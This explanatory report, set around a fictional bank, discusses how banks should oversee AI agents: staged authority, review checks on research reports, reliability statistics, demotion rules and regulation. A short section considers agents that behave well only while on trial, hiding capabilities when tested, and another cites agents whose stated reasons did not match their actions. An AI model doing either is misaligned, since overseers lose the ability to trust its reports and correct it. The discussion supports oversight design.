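The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week gives some reason to doubt the original plan. In a 37.5-hour week, 45 people work about 1,690 hours in total, so each call would have to last about 50 minutes to fill that time. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have saved the work of about nine people. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, and it never said that the bot worked badly. The union claims that calls rose, which could have happened even if the bot was answering some of them.

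Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is often cited as another firm that replaced its staff with AI and regretted it. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality", as Fortune (2025) reported. He now wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a plan to replace outsourced agents with people who work remotely.

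Klarna stayed committed to automation, though. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing most employees who left. ITPro reported that Siemiatkowski later said the change didn't mean large-scale rehiring. By early 2026, Klarna was claiming that its AI assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time staff, according to Sacra's investor research report *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna's experience therefore supports keeping people available for handovers, but not having them answer every question.

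### What McKinsey's 70 to 75% counted

Cost is the main reason to keep the number of those people low. The earlier figure, that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of a service agent's variable running costs (those that rise with the number of tasks), comes from *Where AI agents pay off*, an article by McKinsey, which sells advice on such projects. The text that the language model reads and writes accounts for another 20 to 25%. The percentages exclude computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, which the article treats as fixed costs.

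Oversight is therefore a smaller share of the total cost. In one of McKinsey's examples, an agent that signs up 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and one that signs up 5,000 costs $15,000 to $20,000. Using the midpoints, the second 2,500 customers add about $5,000, which suggests fixed costs of around $7,500. If oversight is 72.5% of variable costs here too, it costs about $3,600 for every 2,500 customers, which is 29% of the total for 2,500 customers and 41% for 5,000.

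The percentage can be high even if people review only a fraction of cases, because their time costs much more than the model's text. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of the cases in which an agent signs up a bank customer. At that rate, $3,600 pays for 250 to 500 reviews at roughly $7 to $15 each.

The text of the article doesn't say how many banks the figure comes from, how McKinsey measured it, or whether "oversight" includes staff who take over conversations. Even if the figure is accurate, a large share isn't a sign of waste, because the share would rise whenever the model became cheaper, with no change in the reviews. McKinsey advises redesigning the work so that fewer cases need review. That makes sense if it means clearer policies and better software checks, but a bank could also reduce reviews by making it harder to reach a person.

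### Customers who can't argue with a bot

Such a change would hurt some customers more than others. In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI, according to The Paypers. One firm keeps a live list of signals that a customer may be vulnerable, and its chatbot uses the list to flag people who may need a human adviser. The FCA's examples of poor practice include AI tools that exclude vulnerable customers by default.

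A live list has an advantage over a fixed one because staff can add a signal when they discover a case the chatbot missed. For example, if staff learned that several elderly customers had been on the phone to a fraudster while they typed, the bank could add "he told me to move the money" to the list that afternoon. But the list only helps people who give a sign. Someone who is ashamed of her debts may not mention them, and someone who doesn't understand the agent's answer may just close the chat. A flag can also be wrong, so it should let the customer choose to talk to a person and not take services away.

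The main objection to service agents is that customers lose money when an agent makes a mistake and they can't dispute it. Moffatt took a screenshot, applied for a refund within days, kept writing to the airline for months, and then brought a case without a lawyer. Many people wouldn't do this for C$650. Suppose Aldermere's agent wrongly refuses 1,000 customers a £25 refund each, and 5% of them complain. The bank repays £1,250 and keeps £23,750, and its records show only 50 unhappy customers.

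Staff make such mistakes too. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada before the first flight, and the tribunal saw no evidence that the employee had explained the rule about applying after travel. Long phone queues are also hard on vulnerable customers, and an agent that answers at three in the morning may be an improvement for somebody who can't wait on the phone during the day. But an agent can repeat a wrong refusal to far more customers than an employee can.

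The checks in the permission table don't catch these errors, because a wrong refusal changes nothing in the bank's records. A wrong refund, by contrast, triggers the £50 ceiling or an approval. Aldermere can fix this by treating a refusal as an action. The agent would have to record the rule it relied on, and the customer would get a button that sends the refusal to a member of staff. Staff should also read a sample of refusals and abandoned chats that never led to a complaint. When they find a mistake, they can search the logs for everyone who got the same answer and repay them, whether or not they asked.

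## Research: checking long work that no quick result will confirm

A customer who gets a wrong answer about a fee may object the same day. If Aldermere's research agent overvalues the pump manufacturer, months will pass before anyone can show the error. Even if the share price then falls, the cause may be a recession that no analyst could have predicted. The bank therefore has to judge a report before publishing it, mostly by checking how the agent reached its conclusions.

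### One report from question to publication

The analyst asks the agent whether the pump manufacturer's shares, which trade at £5, are worth buying. The work goes through six steps:

1. The agent frames the question. It decides how far ahead to look and which companies to compare the manufacturer with.
2. It gathers company filings, transcripts of calls with investors, and industry statistics.
3. It builds a valuation in a spreadsheet.
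4. It weighs the evidence, for example whether a new customer matters more than a lost lawsuit.
5. It writes the report.
6. The analyst signs the report and the bank publishes it.

A wrong number is fairly easy to find by comparing it with the accounts. But the mistakes that matter most are often choices that add no false statement to the report. The agent might compare the manufacturer with fast-growing water-technology firms instead of other pump makers. It might fail to mention that one customer buys 40% of the pumps, or use a growth rate that happens to support the conclusion it has already drafted.

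Software can flag an order for 60 million shares by comparing its size with a limit, but a report built on a bad choice reads as smoothly as one built on a good choice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which people took fluent writing, or just the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. This tendency adds to the automation bias that affects reviewers of any machine's work.

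### A wrong valuation with correct citations

Analysts often value a company by forecasting the cash it will generate and reducing each future amount to allow for the wait and the risk. This is a *discounted cash flow* valuation. A simple version for one share is:

Value = F(1 + g)/(1 + r) + F(1 + g)²/(1 + r)² + … + F(1 + g)⁵/(1 + r)⁵ + later years

Later years = F(1 + g)⁵ × (1 + h) / [(r − h) × (1 + r)⁵]

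- F is the cash the company generated per share last year, here 30p.
- g is the yearly growth of that cash over the next five years.
- h is the growth after that, here 2%.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors want for taking the risk, here 9%.

The agent sets g at 8% and cites three sources. The accounts show that cash grew by 8% a year for the last three years, a trade body expects spending on water equipment to grow by 8% a year, and the chief executive told investors she expected growth to continue. All three citations are correct. The formula gives £1.46 for the first five years and £4.17 for the rest, a total of £5.63. The agent recommends buying, because Aldermere calls a share a "buy" if it is worth at least 10% more than its price and a "sell" if it is worth at least 10% less.

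But most of the recent growth came from a government flood-defence programme that ends next year. The agent read about this on page 94 of the accounts but didn't use it. If g is 2%, the same formula gives £4.37, and the recommendation changes to "sell". A reviewer who checked every citation in the original report would have found nothing wrong.

A reviewer can't check an agent's valuation of a company by looking up the right answer, because professionals disagree a lot. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared valuations that different analysts had built for the same company, using 137 spreadsheets on 65 companies. The typical gap between two analysts' share values was 25%. In 14 comparisons where both analysts used the same year's accounts, the two values were never within 10% of each other. A different number from a colleague wouldn't prove the agent wrong,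 so the reviewer has to examine the agent's reasons.

### Why one approval at the end is weak

When the analyst sees the finished report, the agent has already built twenty pages on an 8% growth rate it chose in the first hour. The report shows her that rate but not the alternatives the agent dropped. If she objects, somebody has to redo the forecast, the valuation and most of the writing, perhaps the night before the deadline. That gives her a reason to accept an assumption she would have questioned earlier.

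An experiment on scientific research shows that long work can go wrong early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions of two unpublished papers about AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computers for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

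The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. Yet the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One author objected that the agent had tested a few signals, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on tests too small to justify the decision, and neither fundamentally changed direction afterwards. An expert who saw only the final paper would have reached the problem more than five days late.

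Other AI systems reviewed the agents' work along the way. They raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Similarly, if a reviewer told Aldermere's agent that 8% looked high, the agent might add a sentence about the risk of slower growth and keep the £5.63.

The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They had spent months on their own answers and might have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI research will soon be automated. They repeated one of the two projects with another company's model and software, and saw most of the same failures. But they didn't test whether a person who stepped in after five hours would have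 rescued the work, so the case for early human checks is still partly inference.

### Five checks along the way

Aldermere could spread its review over the life of the report. The times in this example are invented and add up to four hours, the same as the single review in the earlier break-even calculation.

| Check | What a person does | Time | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the question and plan | Reads a one-page plan that names the comparison companies and the valuation method | 20 minutes | The comparison with water-technology firms |
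| Inspect the sources | Opens the sources behind the ten most important claims and looks for what the agent left out | 40 minutes | The end of the flood-defence programme |
| Recompute key figures | Works out last year's cash per share from the accounts, without looking at the agent's spreadsheet | 1 hour | A one-off gain from a factory sale counted as ordinary income |
| Change the main assumptions | Tries other growth and discount rates | 1 hour | A recommendation that depends on 8% growth |
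| Argue the opposite | Has a colleague write the best case against the recommendation | 1 hour | The customer who buys 40% of the pumps |

The early checks save work, because changing the comparison companies in a plan takes a minute.

Ordinary software can do some of the recalculation. Lu and colleagues used eight automatic tests for serious faults, such as a balance sheet that doesn't balance, forecasts typed in as fixed numbers instead of formulas, and data from after the report's date. One agent's spreadsheet met 96% of the requirements, but its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years. Lu and colleagues capped its score at 40 out of 100 because an analyst couldn't use it.

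Changing the assumptions takes software seconds. A person then has to decide which results are plausible. In Lu and colleagues' data, two analysts' discount rates for the same company typically differed by about 1.5 percentage points. This table shows what a difference of that size does to the pump manufacturer's value:

| Growth for five years | Discount rate 7.5% | Discount rate 9% | Discount rate 10.5% |
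|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £5.56 | £4.37 | £3.60 |
| 5% | £6.34 | £4.97 | £4.08 |
| 8% | £7.22 | £5.63 | £4.61 |

The share is a "buy" at all three growth rates if the discount rate is 7.5%, and at none of them if it is 10.5%. The analyst now knows that she has to defend the discount rate and the growth rate, and that an hour spent on them would help her more than checking another fifty citations. The report's first page should also state that the £5.63 depends on both.

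An agent can draft the opposing case, since the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were good at finding objections, but a person should decide which objections are fatal. As with any second review, the colleague who writes or edits the case should start from the sources, not the agent's finished report.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

People can skip even the simplest of these checks. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The report reviewed a system that automatically penalises people on welfare who miss obligations such as appointments. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. One was a book attributed to a law professor at his university, on a subject outside her field.

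A corrected version, published in October, disclosed that Deloitte had used a system based on the language model GPT-4o. It also omitted an invented quotation from a court case and listed 127 references instead of 141. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the substance of the report and its recommendations hadn't changed, but Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations based on such material.

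The public account doesn't show whether Deloitte's system was an agent or a simpler writing tool, but the failure would have been the same either way. Opening all 141 references, at two minutes each, would have taken less than five hours, but apparently neither Deloitte nor the department did this before publication. Both had people who could have rejected the report, so it formally had human approval.

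Invented references are also the easiest mistakes to expose, because a reader who knows the field can spot one immediately. If every source had been real but the argument had rested on a badly chosen comparison, Rudge would have had much more trouble showing the mistake, and Deloitte might have kept its whole fee.

### Free to read, unable to publish

Aldermere can let the research agent choose its own searches, write its own programs and switch valuation methods. A poor choice wastes some computing time but affects nobody outside the bank. The execution agent needs tighter limits on its method because each of its orders is final. Its output is easier to judge, though, because software can compare an order with the client's lowest price but can't check whether an assumption of 8% growth is sensible.

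The research agent therefore has no tools for publishing, emailing clients or trading. Only the analyst can send a report to the publishing system, using their own login. These restrictions matter more now that some readers are trading agents.

Although the research agent is otherwise free to read, the bank should keep client orders and its investment bankers' files in systems that the agent can't open. If the agent could see the pension fund's order to sell the pump manufacturer's shares, confidential information about a client could influence a published opinion.

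The agent should also keep a record, like the compliance agent's evidence file, that links each claim to its source. For a calculation, the source is the spreadsheet cell or program that produced it. For an assumption, the record should include the evidence for and against it, the alternatives the agent tried, and the name of the person who accepted it.

Lu and colleagues required agents to submit a file giving a source for every key assumption. The pump report would have met this requirement, since the 8% had three sources. With the fuller record, the analyst could have seen whether the agent had tried 2% and why it hadn't used that figure.

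Ordinary software should log the agent's searches, the pages it opens and its drafts as it works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents' stated reasons didn't match what had driven their actions, so an explanation the agent writes afterwards may be wrong even if it sounds sensible.

### How well agents research companies

Agents still get many facts wrong, or at least fail to support them. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at JPMorgan Chase, tested four research agents from 2025 on 25 large American companies. It compared the agents' reports with professional ones and checked whether each cited source supported the claim. The share of supported claims ranged from 53% for Grok's agent to 86% for OpenAI's. Gemini's reports scored highest of the four for quality, but only 70% of their claims had support.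 In a report with about 27 claims, a reader couldn't confirm about eight of them from the citations.

*ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch using tasks designed by more than 50 finance specialists. AI systems answered questions with checkable answers and also wrote reports. OpenAI's o3-deep-research wrote the highest-rated English reports, scoring 72 out of 100, but answered only 37.5% of the English questions correctly. Grok's system scored 56 for its reports and answered 10% of the questions correctly. Li and colleagues call this an "illusion of competence". The two scores use different scales, so the gap between them proves little by itself, but the results show that a bank can't infer an agent's accuracy from how good its reports seem.

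Other tests assess routine construction and judgement separately. Lu and colleagues asked 24 agents to build complete valuations from three years of accounts, and gave people the same tasks.

| Who built the valuation | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Senior analysts | 88.3 |
| Junior analysts | 66.0 |
| Best agent (Claude Fable 5) | 53.4 |
| Finance students | 43.2 |

Every agent did better at building the spreadsheet than at choosing the assumptions, typically by 26 points. The difference for senior analysts was 3.6 points. The agents had no internet access and at most 30 minutes, so they might do better in a bank. Extra training on similar tasks improved the agents' valuations but did not close the gap.

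Forecasts are harder still. In *FinanceHarness*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave agents 400 questions, each set at a past date, and let them search only articles published before that date. An AI grader scored how well each report covered the facts available at the time and how well it anticipated what happened next. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50% on covering the facts and 10% on anticipating later events. The best overall score was 44.9%, from Claude Opus 5 with specialised financial tools. Some of the later events may have been impossible to foresee, so a human expert wouldn't score 100% either.

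Agents also struggle to finish work to a professional standard. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks from investment bankers that took people five hours on average. The best model, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half of the grading criteria, and the bankers rated none of its outputs ready to send to a client. One common problem was inconsistency between files, such as a slide and a spreadsheet giving different numbers.

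According to *FinProBench* (2026), most financial tests don't cover complete reports or valuation models. Those that do often split the grade into many small items. *FinNextAssist* (2026), for example, uses 15,808 items for reports on 64 companies, or about 247 per company. The pump report could pass nearly all of its 247 items and still recommend the wrong trade because of the growth rate.

### How long an agent can work without help

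In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports more success with its own staff's research. The company says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

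That figure covers only successful tasks, so it measures how often success required help, not how often the agents failed. The figure also doesn't separate small clarifications from corrections that saved the project. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the results and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. People at the company still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

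The intern's tasks were well defined, while Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents open questions. Writing a company report involves both kinds of work. Collecting five years of accounts is a well-defined task, but what the end of a flood-defence programme means for growth is an open question. An analyst can therefore have an agent collect the accounts and check them lightly, but should expect to step in on the growth question.

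METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates how quickly their reliability falls as tasks get longer. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its *80% time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% and 27 minutes for 80%.

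Newer models have much longer horizons, but the ratio between those two figures is a useful warning. A bank that read only the larger figure might give the agent a five-hour task and expect it to succeed, when it would fail about half the time. METR fits a curve to success rates at different task lengths. Extending that curve to 95% success would give a horizon of about two minutes, though this estimate is very rough.

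METR cautions that its tasks mostly involve software, come with clear instructions, and have results that a program can score. Its estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes had a plausible range from under two hours to over twenty. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do everything a person can do in that time. A valuation has no program to score it, so METR's figures could easily be too optimistic for this work.

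### The person who signs

In the United States, Regulation AC (Analyst Certification), which the SEC adopted in 2003, requires a named analyst to certify in a research report that it accurately reflects her personal views. She must also state whether any of her pay relates to the recommendation. The regulation defines a research analyst as a "natural person" primarily responsible for the report's content, so an AI agent can't make this certification.

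Rule 2241 of FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, also requires firms to have procedures reasonably designed to ensure that the facts in a report come from reliable information. A rating or price target needs a reasonable basis, a clear explanation of the valuation method, and a fair account of the risks. The rule bars investment bankers from reviewing a report before publication, because they may want to please the company it covers. The colleague who argues the opposite view must therefore come from another part of the bank.

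Neither rule forbids the analyst from using an agent or requires her to build the spreadsheet herself. But if Aldermere's American broker published the pump report, she would be certifying that the 8% growth figure reflected her own view. She could hardly do that honestly if she had never thought about the number. If a manager gives her ten minutes to sign a twenty-page report, the certificate is nearly worthless.

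### Will better models make review unnecessary?

There is a serious case that experts' approval may add little as agents improve. In Haque and colleagues' tests, some agents already beat the professionals on share prices. After six months, the price had reached the target in 57% of Gemini's reports and 40% of the professional ones. The professionals also scored only 1.9 out of 4 for the quality of their assumptions, slightly below Gemini's agent. Experts also grade inconsistently. In Li and colleagues' study, finance experts' scores for the same report differed by about 15 points on average, even after the researchers removed the worst disagreements.

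The share-price result is weaker than it looks. Haque and colleagues generated the agents' reports after the professional ones had come out, and sometimes after the companies had announced their results. They told the agents to use only earlier sources, and the agents cited only those, but an agent could have seen later news without citing it. The test also covered 25 companies over two quarters, which is far too little to establish skill. In revenue forecasts, where luck matters less, the professionals were off by about 11% and the agents by 19% to 25%.

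The disagreement between experts is a better argument, but it mostly counts against reviews that replace the agent's forecast with the reviewer's own. If the analyst changes the agent's £5.63 to her £4.97, she may not have improved anything, but if she finds page 94, she has added a fact that should change anyone's forecast. The five checks are meant to bring out such facts and assumptions, and they can help even when reviewers would choose different final numbers.

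Better models will probably shorten some checks more than others. Once an agent's citations have proved reliable in the bank's own tests, staff could check a sample of them and leave most of the arithmetic to software. The judgement gap that Lu and colleagues measured suggests that staff should still spend as much time on the plan, the main assumptions and the opposing case, which take 2 hours 20 minutes of the original four hours in the pump example.

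## When a track record justifies giving an agent more authority

Aldermere's service agent can refund up to £50 without asking anyone. Suppose it has paid 200 such refunds with no known mistake, and the head of customer service wants to raise the limit to £200. The record is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that gets one refund in 67 wrong still has about a 5% chance of making 200 in a row without a mistake, and because none of these refunds was over £50.

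### Four steps towards more authority

A bank can widen an agent's authority in steps, so that each step provides some of the evidence for the next.

| Step | What the agent does with a refund request | What the bank learns | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run beside staff, without effect | Logs a decision that staff don't see | How often the agent and staff disagree, and who was right | How customers respond to the agent |
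| Recommend | Proposes a decision to staff | Whether its reasons hold up | How it would do without staff |
| Act on small cases | Pays up to £50 | How often its refunds are wrong | Larger and more complicated claims |
| Act within higher limits | Pays up to £200, later £500 | How often larger refunds are wrong | Rare events |

Running the agent alongside staff who don't see its answers gives the cleanest evidence, because automation bias can't affect their decisions. At every later step, the bank should therefore keep hiding the agent's answers from staff in some cases.

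An agent's record on small cases is also weak evidence of how it will handle large ones. A £500 refund attracts more fraud than a £25 one and more often involves a real dispute. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that an agent hold authority separately for each skill, starting with a period in which it only observes. The agent can't promote itself, and later promotions require both evidence that it is competent at that skill and a recorded decision by a person. Under this scheme, explaining fees well 10,000 times wouldn't help the service agent gain the power to close accounts.

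*Soei* (2026) sets out five levels for coding agents, each requiring more evidence than the last. An agent that only suggests code needs no record, because a person applies every change. An agent that deploys code unattended needs a signed record of where each piece of work came from and a log that can be replayed.

### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

Widening an agent's authority in steps has international support. An AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to a consensus document, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and a companion report on managing agents. The companion report argues that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, people can't approve each one, and those who try stop reading the prompts. Firms should therefore match human checks to the risk and reversibility of an action, and relax approvals only once an agent has shown that it is reliable.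 The deploying firm should decide under what conditions it will expand or restrict the agent's autonomy. The report acknowledges that governance frameworks and regulation haven't caught up with this approach.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) likewise bases progress through its four stages on demonstrated reliability, not assumed readiness.

The comparison with staff promotions is limited, because a good record last year isn't enough to justify an agent's authority now. When Aldermere gives a clerk a higher refund limit after a good year, it relies partly on her wish to keep her job and reputation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents have no professional responsibility or career to protect. It concludes that an agent's authority has to stay justified by current evidence, especially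 if the agent learns or modifies itself while in use.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an agent gets each case wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on an agent's error rate is about 3/n. For 200 error-free refunds, the bound is 1.5%. This approximation, called the *rule of three*, works well when n is above 30.

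A bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 clean cases. At the bigger invented bank, the time needed to collect them varies enormously.

| Work | Volume | Time to collect 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share orders | 10,000 an hour | 18 minutes |
| Customer conversations | 1,000 an hour | 3 hours |
| Compliance alerts | 100 an hour | 30 hours |
| Research reports | 1 a day | Over 8 years, or 12 without weekends |

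One error raises the number of cases needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. An agent that gets 3% of conversations wrong, as in the earlier example, would make about 90 errors in 3,000. More data would only confirm that its error rate is far above 0.1%.

A bank may not need to show an error rate as low as 0.1%. Reviewing every compliance alert stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below $20 / (0.6 × $5,000), or 0.67%, by the break-even test with the earlier figures and no cost of waiting. Showing that an agent is below this threshold takes 450 alerts handled without an error, which is less than a day's work. For research reports, the threshold is 1.2%, and showing that an agent is below it takes 250 reports without an error, or about a working year. But the research agent in that example gets 30% of its reports wrong, so it has less than one chance in a thousand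 of producing even 20 correct reports in a row.

Kang's proposed criteria for relaxing oversight of agents that write code for regulated firms include at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the compliance function. Twenty clean deployments by themselves are weak evidence, because the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 14% at 95% confidence. An agent that fails in 5% of deployments would meet this criterion 36% of the time. Twenty may be enough for an internal tool that the firm can easily roll back, but not for software that approves loans.

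### Telling skill from luck

Forecasts are even harder to judge, because luck affects the results. Suppose the research agent predicts whether each company's shares will beat the market, and the bank wants to know if it is right 55% of the time or just guessing. The number of independent forecasts needed is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 620

The 1.645 limits the chance that a guesser passes the test to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an agent whose true accuracy is 55% an 80% chance of passing. The 0.05 is the difference between 55% and the guesser's 50%. At one forecast a day, the bank needs about two and a half working years, plus the wait for the last forecasts to come due. It would probably take longer, because forecasts about similar companies aren't independent.

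One of the trading agents that Naja and colleagues studied won 55.1% of its 178 trades, the highest share of the four. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 10% of the time. About three quarters of its trades were bets on falling prices, in a period when the market fell by 29% before it recovered, so the agent may have suited that market without being skilled. Naja and colleagues say their results don't prove a lasting edge.

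### What a clean record leaves out

The rule of three counts only errors that somebody recognises, so a clean record proves nothing if nobody checks the agent's work. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for treatments with no reported harms, but says to check first how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. If the people who check an agent's work catch a share d of its errors, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). If they catch 60%, the bank needs 5,000 clean alerts instead of 3,000 for a bound of 0.1%.

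Easy cases can also make the record look stronger than it is. In the earlier compliance example, 95% of alerts were false, so 3,000 alerts contain only about 150 real cases. An agent that wrongly closes none of those could still be missing up to 2% of real cases overall. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 real cases without a miss, or about 60,000 alerts, which is 15 weeks' work at 40 hours a week. Missed laundering rarely comes to light on its own, so the bank also has to sample closed alerts to find the errors.

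The rule also assumes that cases are independent, but the 3,000 share orders in 18 minutes all come from one morning, one market and one price feed. If the correlation between errors is only 0.01, the earlier formula for equivalent independent forecasters suggests that the 3,000 orders are roughly equivalent to 97 independent ones, which raises the bound from 0.1% to about 3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that a run without failures builds confidence only if other evidence rules out the pessimistic explanations for it. At a bank, one such explanation is that nothing difficult happened that morning. A record spread over many days, shares and market conditions is therefore much stronger evidence than the same number of orders in a row.

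Even a long record may not include the conditions that matter most. An 18-minute trial has about one chance in 25,000 of overlapping with the six-minute fault in the earlier example, which occurs once every five years. A year of trading in calm markets is little evidence of how an agent would trade in a crash. The bank can replay data from old crashes, with names and dates disguised because the model may have been trained on their outcomes, but the next crash may be different. The bank should therefore keep hard limits on the size and price of orders, however good the agent's record is.

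People also adapt to the agent. If fraudsters discover that Aldermere pays claims below £200 automatically, they will send in more claims for £190, and the agent's record under the £50 limit won't show how it handles them.

### When the model changes

A model update can immediately make an agent's track record out of date. Safety engineers have long had a similar problem when a product that worked well in one setting is needed in another. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a European railway standard that, at the two highest safety levels, requires a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. By comparison, a bank may change its language model several times in two years.

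The most cautious way to handle an update is to treat the updated agent as new and have it work beside staff again. A faster way is to run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 past alerts and have staff read only those where the decisions differ. If the versions disagree on 2%, staff read 60 alerts in 20 hours, instead of all 3,000 in 1,000 hours. This comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the bank still needs its usual checks.

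When a bank repairs a fault in an agent, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair made no difference than to restart the count of clean cases. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a result by Littlewood and Wright that shows this.

Suppose Aldermere wants a 95% chance that the compliance agent will get the next 100 alerts right, and initially considers every error rate equally likely. The agent must first handle about 1,900 alerts without a mistake. If it makes a mistake on alert 1,000, it must then get about another 1,900 right if Aldermere restarts the count, or about another 2,850 if Aldermere keeps the failure in the record.

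### Could an agent behave well only while it is on trial?

The Singapore document calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, because the model might hide what it can do or only appear to follow its instructions. This concern comes mainly from safety tests of advanced models, not from banks. But a trial can mislead a bank even if the agent has no hidden aim. For example, one of the models Wang and Saxena tested usually ignored a famous hoax that it had apparently recognised.

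The same precautions help in either case. The agent should run beside staff on live requests, so nothing in a request shows whether the agent's decision will count. After promotion, the bank should keep checking a random sample that the agent can't predict. Hard limits cap the damage if it misbehaves anyway. These measures cost little enough to be justified even without strong evidence that a bank's agent would deceive anyone. However, they won't reveal behaviour that appears only in a rare situation.

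### How people come to trust agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers evidence on how trust in an agent grows. It uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 to examine how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

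Among the company's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This pattern would be expected if the agent had earned users' trust, but the study can't show that trust grew because of the agent's record. Users had to approve every action by default, so some may simply have learned how to turn that setting off. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The study also notes that software is easy to test, and that trust may grow more slowly in fields such as finance, where checking an agent's output takes more effort.

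Fatigue may also explain some of the increase. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that people look harder at a few larger decisions than at many small ones.

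In August 2026 the company began replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, which had blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The agent can now do more without asking, largely because of evidence about the check rather than its own track record. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that this is better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through and wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

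### Taking authority away again

An agent should lose authority more easily than it gains it. Demoting a good agent by mistake wastes some staff time, but leaving a faulty one in place can do far more harm. In *The Digital Apprentice*, promotion needs a person's consent, but the system demotes the agent automatically when quality falls. *Soei* does the same and gives the example of a model upgrade that makes one of its measures worse. Kang would tighten oversight immediately after an anomaly, a security incident, a change in regulation, a widening of the agent's scope or a new link to a function that regulators consider strategic. Claude Code's automated check applies a simple version of this rule. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

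The bank should choose carefully how many errors trigger a demotion. Suppose staff check 100 cases a week from an agent that gets 1% wrong. If two errors in a week trigger a demotion, the agent will lose its authority about once a month through bad luck. If the trigger is five errors, this will happen about once every six years. If the error rate rises to 10%, the bank will still have a 98% chance of catching the rise within a week. A single very harmful error should trigger a demotion whatever the count.

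Demotion also works only if people are available to take over. If the bigger bank's compliance agent loses the power to close alerts, the bank needs 34 people to review them all. A bank that has cut those jobs will be tempted to leave the agent running during the investigation. Before widening an agent's authority, a bank should therefore decide who would take the work back and have them keep doing enough of it to stay competent.

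## How financial regulators tie human control to risk

So far Aldermere has mostly decided how closely to watch each agent. The main exceptions are the laws on trading limits and on who signs research. Regulators have also written rules and guidance that cover all of a bank's AI. They usually expect the bank to match human oversight to risk, but leave it to work out how much oversight that means. If an agent makes a mistake, the bank answers for it, and in Britain a senior manager may have to answer too.

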